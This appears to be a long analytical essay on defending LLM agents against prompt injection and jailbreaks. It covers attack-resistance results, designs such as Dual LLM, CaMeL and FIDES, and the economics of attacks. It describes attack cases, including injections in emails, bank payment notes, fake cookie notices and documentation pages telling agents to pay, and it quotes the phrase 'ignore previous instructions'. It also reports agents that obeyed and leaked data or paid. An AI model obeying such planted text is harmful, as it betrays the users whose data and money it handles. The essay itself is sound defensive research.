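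However, the table exaggerates how easily a criminal could hijack a Gemini product. In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside safeguards switched on, using harmful goals from AgentDojo. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 queries per scenario, they succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. On the harmless goals, with no safeguards and 150 queries, GLM-5.3 had succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios. Because the goals, the safeguards and the number of queries all changed, the difference can't be credited to the safeguards alone.

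### Whether capability favours attack or defence

Kurakin and colleagues emphasise that better models make better attackers. When Gemini 4 Argon replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 73% to 34%. But when Gemini 4 Argon was also the defender, resistance rose to 87%, more than making up for the stronger attacker.

The results for models attacking copies of themselves support the same conclusion. Across the four models from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon, resistance within 150 queries was 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%. In this family, defence has gained on attack overall, though not at every step. Kurakin and colleagues published full-budget results only for attacks by Argon, so it is unknown whether defence has also gained on more persistent attackers.

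General capability doesn't explain this gain. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on standard capability tests, yet none resisted any of the four attackers in more than 9% of scenarios. In the Gray Swan competition, models that scored higher on a difficult science test were slightly harder to attack, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A developer's work on defence seems to matter more than the model's capability, as UK AISI also found with jailbreaks.

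Capability may matter more for attackers. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at hacking are also better at prompt injection, but they compared only five attackers, and the pattern depends heavily on Argon, which was far ahead at both. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the hacking test and Kimi K3 scored 32%, yet each beat Argon in only about 3% of scenarios. Training a model specifically to attack can also make it much stronger. GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model and on GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on those attacks, and it resisted most of them, so the advantage went to whichever side had trained most recently against the other.

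That puts agents on older models at a disadvantage. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks from a copy of itself in 82% of scenarios, but it resisted attacks from Argon, a newer model, in only 31%, falling to 6% at the full budget. Companies often keep smaller or older models in service because they are cheaper, which gives them more reason to limit what their agents are allowed to do.

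## Limiting what a manipulated model can do, 2023 to 2026

Training has made models harder to manipulate, but a developer who needs firmer protection has to assume that attackers will sometimes succeed. Since 2023, researchers have designed agents in which conventional software limits the damage an attack can do, regardless of what the model has read. The strictest designs stopped nearly every attack in standard tests but often left more than half of the user's ordinary tasks unfinished.

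### How databases solved a similar problem

Programmers already have a complete fix for SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname and inserts whatever the visitor types into a ready-made command. For a customer called O'Brien, the database receives:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`

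Apostrophes mark the beginning and end of a value, so the database treats "O" as the whole name and the rest as part of the command. Here it reports an error. An attacker would type text in which the rest was a working command, and the database would run it.

A parameterised query sends the command and the value separately:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?`
`Value: O'Brien`

The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the value, so nothing in the value can change what the command does. The defence doesn't depend on judging whether the text looks malicious, and it works just as well against attacks nobody has thought of yet. It still took years to spread. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to better default settings.

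Language models have no equivalent, because they process instructions and data together. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only limit what a language model can do.

Prompt injection can also do more damage than SQL injection. Schneier and colleagues point out that SQL injection mostly affects the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to use. David C advises developers to plan as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software.

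### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed one way to do this. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes things between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

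1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email under the name VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller gives the email to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model never sees it.

An injection in the email may well manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can only return text. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

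It also let an attacker change the data used in a plan without changing the plan itself. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then carries out its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

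### One email task in CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind described this hole in 2025 and closed it with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and turns it into a short program. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
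2. CaMeL's own software runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model finds an address, which also gets the untrusted label because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the software asks the user.

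If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards mail. If an attacker replaces Bob's address, the policy check catches the change. But the check also interrupts the user when the email contains Bob's real address and the settings don't list it. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies. This worries Willison, who finds security policies hard to think through even after two decades in the field.

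### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but chooses its actions one at a time. The labels record how far to trust each piece of data and who may read it. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one file, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may receive a summary of both.

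FIDES hides untrusted data from its planning model, as Willison's design does. The planner can still read the data, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted, and the policies block most of the important actions. Often the planner needs only a small part of the data. To check for a meeting request, it can have the quarantined model read the emails and answer yes or no. A one-word answer is unlikely to carry an instruction, though an attacker could still make it wrong.

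Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in many of the earlier tests. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policies, and never against FIDES with its policies. The table shows the share of harmless tasks that each agent completed.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
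|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding policies to an ordinary agent blocks much of what it can do, because the agent reads untrusted text early on and the policies then allow few actions. Hiding the text restores some of this ability, except in travel tasks, where the policies hardly restricted the ordinary agent and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the hidden data.

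### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later run of CaMeL on the same tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%). In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), four of the five models tested completed between 73% and 89% of AgentDojo's tasks without CaMeL. The two studies may have used different models, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

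Some of CaMeL's safety comes from failing to complete tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that in many of the runs where CaMeL blocked an attack, it also left the user's task unfinished, often because the model had written an incomplete program. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested generally lost less usefulness under CaMeL.

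*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) separates the effect of the fixed plan from that of the policies. CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Across the completed attack runs for both models tested, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 with them. The policies therefore cut task completion by almost half and stopped very few extra attacks. But these were static attacks, and an attacker who knew that CaMeL had no policies would concentrate on what the plan allows, such as replacing Bob's address.

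The same paper presents Randori, an agent that can decide before it reads anything to accept a specific piece of outside data for a specific purpose. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Many of CaMeL's failures to complete tasks may therefore come from the way its policies are written.

Looser limits can also have little effect on how many tasks an agent completes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against attacks that adapted over six rounds. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced completed tasks the most on four of five models. Progent, which restricts an agent to the tools that a request seems to need, reduced completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time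 with no defence. Many businesses might accept the remaining risk for work where a mistake does little harm.

### Attacks that remain

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The payment matched the user's request, and the labels could not show that the bill was false. Blocking every payment based on a file would have stopped the attacks but also made the task impossible.

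Ma and colleagues found that requests of this kind are common and especially risky. When a user asked an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, for example, the agent had to take its instructions from the list. With no defence, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests, compared with at most 63.9% on more specific ones. Progent and similar defences kept the rate to 11% or less, but often by limiting the agent to reading, so it couldn't do the tasks on the list. *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, likewise found that defences made GPT-4o agents much less useful.

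An attack can also pass from one protected agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all protected by CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants, the second summarised the results and the third sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database reached the third agent in the summary. That agent treated everything it received from the second as a user's request, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent followed its own plan.

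In its main test, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Peters-Gill and colleagues reduced it to zero by making agents communicate through parameterised queries, in which the message is fixed and outside data goes in a separate field.

The method works less well for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model has to prepare for every pop-up and error message without seeing the screen. Its plans used about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

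Attackers could also exploit steps already in the plan. A plan might include a step that closes any cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and clicking on it took the agent to a malicious site. A policy can restrict a tool called "send email", but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that instead checks the requests the computer sends to websites. This lets it identify many actions, but it can't yet check the meaning of free-form text in an otherwise allowed request.

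### Forbidden combinations

A simpler approach is to deny an agent some combinations of abilities. An injection can steal data only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out. Willison later called this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An agent can safely summarise private email if it can't contact anyone else, and it can safely read strangers' web pages if it has no access to private data.

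"Contact" has to include some actions that look harmless. Willison explained in 2023 that an assistant can leak a password by displaying a picture, because the user's computer requests the picture from an address that may contain the password. A link can leak it the same way if the user clicks on it. An agent that can delete files or make payments also needs protection from untrusted text, even if it has no secrets to leak.

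David C recommends a broader rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from somebody, it should have only the powers that the developer would give that person. A stranger who sends an email can't issue refunds, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to issue them either.

These rules are easy to check and need no new kind of model, but they exclude many of the products that companies most want to sell. A shopping agent, for example, has to read sellers' descriptions, know the customer's card number and send money. FIDES and CaMeL are designed to make such products possible by applying the rules to each piece of data rather than to the whole agent.

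### Asking the user

Commercial agents mostly deal with the problem by asking for permission. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Computer Use and GitHub Copilot all rely on the user to confirm consequential actions. Copilot's chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without asking and requests approval for the others. The agent can still do almost any task, but the user has to stay nearby to answer its requests.

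People soon stop reading approval requests. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user will see a malicious request about once every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Willison expected users to click "OK" as fast as possible. In 2025 he noted that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, had just fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

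Labels can reduce how often the software asks the user for approval, because it needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. Kolluri and colleagues found that basic labels reduced approvals in AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. However, the user then has to notice anything suspicious in the email, including any text an attacker has hidden.

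Kolluri and colleagues argue that studies of FIDES and CaMeL exaggerate how much such designs reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, a loss those studies put at up to 30%. The studies give the protected agent no human help and compare it with an agent that acts without asking permission. That comparison matters to someone who wants an agent to work unattended, but a company that would require approval anyway benefits from fewer interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent would need and assumed the user would give them, so their results don't show how often a real user would approve an attack.

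### Checking answers for known secrets

Ordinary software can also check what a model writes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets, such as a login code, and told it to protect them. An attacking model wrote ten messages per round and learned from the replies. A filter on the user's messages failed first, after 39 rounds. Defences that relied on warnings, marks around the user's text, ranked instructions or repeated rules all failed within 277 rounds.

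The exception was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the developer's instructions, which held the secrets. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000, or 30,000 in total, so the 15,000 may refer to each of the two set-ups they tested. The check runs outside the model, so no wording in a prompt can override it.

The check's task was about as easy as possible, because it was given every secret in advance and only had to find exact copies. The researchers measured leaks the same way, so a reply that spelled out a secret backwards or in code would have passed the check and counted as safe. This almost guaranteed a score of zero. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses paraphrased and encoded leaks, and they tested only single-message conversations. Their company, Swept AI, sells security testing.

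The model-based defences also did better together than the headline suggests. When Deep and colleagues combined them all without the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks revealed something, but none scored high enough to have revealed a complete secret. The study's most useful advice is to keep passwords out of the model's instructions. A separate program can log in for the model, which then has no password to reveal.

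Similar checks can protect an action if its permitted choices form a short list. A bank's software can refuse any payment to an account that the customer hasn't saved, regardless of the agent's output. The contents of an email can't be checked this way because no such list exists for them.

### Whether this answers the claim

Willison's quarantined model and CaMeL's policies are built on the assumption that attackers will keep finding words that fool a model, which is much of the case against prompt-level defences. They avoid Felker's classification game instead of winning it, much as operating system makers turned to code signing and app stores when virus signatures could no longer keep up.

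Limits on what a manipulated model can do don't make prompt-level defences unnecessary. Software can guarantee that an agent won't email a stranger, but not that the agent's summary is accurate, that a bill is genuine or that a cookie notice is real. When the user leaves these judgements to the agent, the main protection is still the model's training to resist manipulation.

Combining the two kinds of defence helps, but less than multiplying their rates would suggest. Suppose a model obeys 1% of injections and the software allows a tenth of the actions that injections request. An attacker who knows the limits will request only permitted actions, so 1% of attacks will succeed rather than 0.1%. The limits still reduce the damage those attacks can do, since the attacker may be able to add a false meeting to a calendar but not empty a bank account.

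## The conditions that decided the earlier contests, applied to prompts

Attackers got past all the earlier defences, yet spam filters still protect inboxes, while websites have mostly stopped trusting CAPTCHA puzzles. Whether a defence held depended more on how much each attempt cost, how much it earned and how long it kept working than on whether an attack was possible. By the same standard, companies that run their own models are in a fairly good position against jailbreaks and a weaker one against prompt injection, but nobody can stop the owner of an open-weight model from misusing it.

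### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. When American customers disputed cash-machine withdrawals, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so the banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Security problems are likely whenever the people who can protect a system don't bear the losses when it fails. This applies to an AI agent if its developer controls the defences and its user bears the losses.

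The same paper contains an argument that attackers must win. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that they include the attacker's bug is 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't fit the other figures, but the point is the same.) Anderson suggests two ways out. One fix may remove a whole class of bugs, or programmers may make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. Training models on new kinds of attack is an attempt at the first, and CaMeL's small controlling program is an attempt at the second.

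Anderson's attacker keeps going until something works, but Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, doubts that most people ever face anyone so persistent. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he points out that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million criminals by 1,000 to 1. If every gap in a defence led to disaster, most users would have been hacked long ago, because most of them ignore most security advice. Willison is right that a determined attacker with a single target will find a 1% gap, but that doesn't explain what happens to users who never face such an attacker.

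Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk, notes that ten million phishing emails cost hardly more to send than five million. A targeted attack requires work on each victim, so it reaches far fewer people and pays only if those people are worth much more than average.

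Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, shows that an attack can be unprofitable even when many good victims exist, because the attacker wastes effort on people who yield nothing. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everybody else. Defenders have the same difficulty when attacks are rare and most of their alarms are false.

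Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of a customer's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Banks can reverse most transfers, so even a thief with a stolen password needs accomplices to turn the money into something irreversible. Herley argues that the supply of accomplices limits the trade more than the supply of passwords does.

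### What an attack earns

These arguments fit into one formula:

profit = attempts × (success rate × gain − cost per attempt) − fixed cost

The gain is what the attacker keeps from one success after turning it into money. The fixed cost covers work done once, such as developing a jailbreak. How long the attack keeps working limits the number of attempts.

An attack might cost $10,000 to develop and 10 cents per attempt, succeed 0.5% of the time and yield $100 per success. The average attempt then brings in 50 cents, or 40 cents after costs, so the attacker breaks even after 25,000 attempts. A filter that cuts the success rate to 0.1% reduces the average income to 10 cents, which only covers the cost of the attempt, so the attacker never recovers the development cost. If the defender instead leaves the success rate at 0.5% but blocks the attack after 10,000 attempts, the attacker recovers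 only $4,000 of the $10,000. A defence that lets every new attack through at first can therefore still make attacks unprofitable if it blocks each one soon enough.

### Six conditions

Each condition in the table affects part of this formula. An attacker who needs volume must make many attempts, which gives the defender more chances to notice them. Penalties for failure make each attempt riskier, and evidence that is hard to forge makes each attempt harder. Private rehearsal lets the attacker fail unobserved, and quick updates shorten the time an attack keeps working. Progress in AI can change any of these conditions.

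| Condition | Virus signatures | Bulk spam | CAPTCHA puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker need volume? | Often, but one file can be enough against a chosen company | Yes, millions of messages per sale | Usually, because one account earns little |
| Does failure cost anything? | Little, since a new disguise costs about $25 | Some, since providers block addresses and domains | Almost nothing, since a bot can try another puzzle |
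| Can the attacker rehearse in private? | Yes, on a copy of the scanner | Only partly, since large providers see the tests | Yes, on saved puzzles |
| Does the defender see attacks centrally and update quickly? | Too slowly, since analysts need a sample first | Yes, through millions of users' reports | Yes, but each new puzzle bought less time |
| Does the defender have evidence that is hard to forge? | No, since a disguise can change every byte | Yes, from senders' domains and past behaviour | No, only the answer to the puzzle |
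| Does AI progress erode the defence? | Little, since disguises were already cheap | Partly, since wording reveals less, but filters improve too | Yes, since programs overtook people |
| Outcome | Near abandonment as the main barrier | Containment | Near abandonment as a test of who is human |

Three contests aren't enough to show which of six conditions mattered most, but comparisons in which only one or two conditions changed are more informative. Criminals kept disguising their files in the same ways, yet antivirus companies recovered after they added file reputation, which criminals could neither test in private nor easily fake. Business email compromise passes through the same mail systems as bulk spam but needs only a few messages, and it cost American victims about $3 billion in 2025. Distorted text kept most bots out until programs could read it better than people could. So private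 testing by attackers, low volume and AI progress have each been enough to undermine a defence that otherwise worked.

### What a ban is worth

Penalties for failure matter more than they seem to. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure leads to a permanent ban 10% of the time. Without bans, a patient attacker is almost certain to succeed eventually. With them, each attempt ends in success with probability 0.01, in a ban with probability 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that success comes before the ban is

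0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.092

or about 9%. A weak classifier and an occasional ban have together stopped ten attackers out of eleven.

This lasts only until the attacker opens another account. Ten accounts raise the chance of success to about 62%, and on average the attacker needs 11. If an account costs $1, the jailbreak costs about $11 in accounts. If the company asks for a verified phone number, a payment card and some form of identification, and a new set costs $100, the total rises to about $1,100. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% would raise the average number of accounts needed from 11 to about 101. Making accounts ten times as expensive therefore does roughly as much good as making the classifier nearly ten times as hard to beat.

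The risk of banning honest users limits how freely a company can ban accounts. Anthropic's newest published classifier refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If those refusals were random and each carried a 10% chance of a permanent ban, about 5% of customers would lose their accounts within 1,000 messages. A company therefore has to wait for several suspicious messages or have a person review the account before banning anyone, and both give the attacker extra attempts.

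### Jailbreaks of hosted models

For a model that runs on its developer's computers, most of the conditions favour the defence. The attacker can't copy the classifier and practise on it privately. The developer sees every attempt, can link attempts from one account and can update the defence for all users at once. Schneier and colleagues observe that any particular jailbreak works less well over time as vendors change their models and filters, though the underlying weakness remains. AI progress helps both sides, whereas with CAPTCHAs it helped only the attacker.

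Evidence that is hard to forge is scarcer. An account's history and its owner's identity are some evidence of who is asking, but a new customer has no history, and a security researcher may ask the same questions as a criminal. Readings of the model's internal states may be harder to fake.

Of these conditions, volume varies most. A criminal who wants help with small frauds needs a cheap jailbreak that lasts. If it costs several thousand dollars and the developer blocks it within a week, the criminal will probably lose money. A gang that expects to steal $100,000 from one company can easily afford the same jailbreak. But the gang will pay for it only if the well-guarded model offers something that an easier one, such as Grok 4.5, doesn't. FAR.AI put the price of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58, based on its tests.

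Anderson's work on incentives helps explain such differences between developers. The victims of a jailbreak are usually neither the developer nor its customers. The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cites, described a similar problem in which people who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computers wouldn't spend $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon. Varian's remedy was to make network operators pay for attacks that started on their networks. Penalties won't improve the worst defences, though, if they fall on well-defended models. When the US government imposed a heavy penalty over a jailbreak in June 2026, it fell on Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the two models that FAR.AI's software failed to break the following month.

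### Prompt injection

Prompt injection looks less favourable for the defender, mainly because the attacker loses so little when an attempt fails. Someone who hides instructions on a web page has no account with the model's developer to lose, and the page can stay up after a thousand agents have ignored it. Schneier and colleagues note that a single poisoned page or document can affect every user whose application retrieves it. The attack is scalable in Herley's terms, since reaching an extra victim takes no extra work.

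Other ways of delivering an injection are easier to trace. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which they sent a customer of the online bank Bunq €0.02 with an injection in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could be used to deliver a convincing phishing message. A real attacker would need a bank account as well as the two cents, and the bank could close the account after the first complaint. Vissers and Van hamme's company sells protection against such attacks.

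Prompt injections are easier to rehearse than jailbreaks. An attacker can buy the same agent the victim uses, point it at a private page and watch what it does. The developer could see these tests, but they may look like an ordinary customer's browsing. The attacker still has to guess what instructions, tools and detectors a particular company has added.

Developers of popular agents can respond to attacks centrally, and some do so quickly. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), Google took four days to patch its Gemini command-line agent after security researchers showed that hidden text in a bug report could make it leak secret keys. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that injection isn't a problem a company solves before moving on. Email providers treat spam similarly. A company that builds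 its own agent on an older model gets much less of this help and has fewer attacks to learn from.

The defender's best evidence is where a piece of text came from, which the software that fetched it can record with certainty. FIDES and CaMeL use this information directly, but a defence that relies on a model to infer the source of text from its style loses most of that advantage.

### Injections found in 2026

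Two large studies have looked for injections on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in an archive collected in October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources, which scan for internet-connected computers, brought the total to 15,387.

Few of these were attempts at theft. Only 13 tried to extract data, such as a system's secrets or its developer's instructions. About 8,900 tried to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense, and 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Many others came from website owners defending themselves. Roughly 4,100 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to expose bots, for example by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word.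 (Some injections had more than one purpose.)

They were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise sample pages, the models obeyed at most 8% of the time when the page was plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

Google searched the same archive and reported in April 2026 that most injections were pranks or attempts to influence search results or keep AI systems away. The few that aimed at theft or destruction were crude, and hardly any used the methods researchers had already published. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated campaigns, but thought that templates shared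 between websites pointed to organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

These searches probably underestimate skilled attackers. Both began with lists of familiar phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", so they worked much like virus signatures. The injections that succeed against the best models in laboratory tests often read like routine office notes and contain no such phrase. The archive also leaves out private email and shared documents, where an attacker targeting a particular company would place an injection.

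Matching familiar phrases also flags harmless text. About half of the 31,206 matches that Khodayari and colleagues found were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on live attacks with a notice to AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the report. A detector that blocked every page addressing AI agents would block that report as well.

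Newer figures suggest faster growth. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, and that they approached 1% of all prompts it observed. Wider use of agents or a more sensitive detector may explain some of the increase, and the detections include false alarms.

Evidence of losses is much thinner. The security company Zscaler reported finding two campaigns on live websites. One used a fake software documentation page with hidden instructions for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built an agent that could make payments with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox. Four of them paid. The other campaign promoted a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models accepted it as genuine in some versions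 of the test, but none did when they could also see the real site.

The cryptocurrency address on the fake documentation page had received money, but never the amount the page asked for, according to SC Media, so the payments may have come from some other fraud. Zscaler's director of security research suspects that the criminals chose a small price to stay below agents' spending limits. That would make the attack harder to stop but much less profitable. If agents paid as often as Zscaler's 26 models did, about 15% of the time, each visit would bring in an average of 46 cents, and the criminals would need nearly 2,200 visits from agents with the power to pay to make $1,000. Real agents probably pay less often, since the models that paid included old ones and few agents have unlimited spending.

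Google and Khodayari et al. counted injections rather than victims, so the payments to that one address are the closest we have to a measure of losses. Victims may also miss an attack or mistake it for an ordinary error by the agent. But known losses so far are nowhere near the billions lost to business email compromise each year.

This could mean that the defences are working, or that few agents yet have enough access to be worth attacking. Google favours the second explanation. It says that attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort, that older AI systems often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably even after a successful injection, and that more capable agents and automated attacks will make attacks more worthwhile. The small losses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about how well prompt-level defences will work when agents routinely handle money.

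### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls everything the defender would need. A user who wants forbidden help can practise in private indefinitely, without being banned or seen by the developer. The user can also remove the defences, which even a virus writer with a copy of the scanner couldn't do on the victim's computer. All the work comes up front, and once one person publishes an altered version, everyone else can skip nearly all of it. Under these conditions, prompt-level defences can't contain deliberate misuse, and they do worse than virus signatures did.

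As these models improve, jailbreaks of hosted models also become less valuable, because attackers can get more of the same help for free.

With prompt injection, by contrast, the person running the open-weight model is the potential victim and wants the defence to work. That person can add detectors, restrict the agent's tools and keep the set-up secret. But attackers can study an exact copy of the model, including its internal calculations, and the person running it gets no automatic updates. Limits enforced by ordinary software matter more here, since they don't weaken when the attacker has studied the model.

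### Where the comparison breaks down

People who expect defenders to lose tend to cite spam and antivirus. SQL injection suggests the opposite, because parameterised queries prevent it wherever programmers use them. A count of past wins and losses therefore depends heavily on who chose the cases, and is weak evidence about prompts.

Herley limits the theory to criminals who want money. A government spying on a dissident or a group trying to build a biological weapon doesn't need to make a profit. Such attackers still have limited time, skill and money, so making attacks harder helps. But making attacks unprofitable on average offers little protection when a single success could kill thousands of people.

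The theory also assumes that targeted attacks need human effort, and language models lower the cost of that work. Suppose that knowing a dog's name would let a thief take $500 from one bank customer in 10,000. If each name costs 10 cents to find, a million names cost $100,000 and bring in $50,000. If an AI agent can find them for one cent each, the thief makes $40,000. Attacks that were safe to ignore in 2011 may therefore become profitable.

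Copies of a model also don't vary the way people do. Florêncio and Herley argue that a mass attacker faces the combined effort of all users, some careful and some careless, rather than only the weakest. If a million people use the same agent, an injection that fools one copy may well fool most of the others. An attack success rate of 1% could then mean that 99 out of 100 attacks fail everywhere and one works on nearly everyone until the developer fixes it. Losses would come in rare, large bursts, which a year of records with few losses wouldn't predict. The fix would reach everyone as fast as the attack did.

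Finally, the defender decides how much a successful injection is worth to the attacker. Better defences may well lead companies to give agents more freedom, whereas better spam filters didn't lead people to give their email programs more power over their bank accounts. If a company cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1% and then raises the agent's spending limit from $100 to $1,000, an attacker who can take the full amount still gains an average of $1 per attempt.
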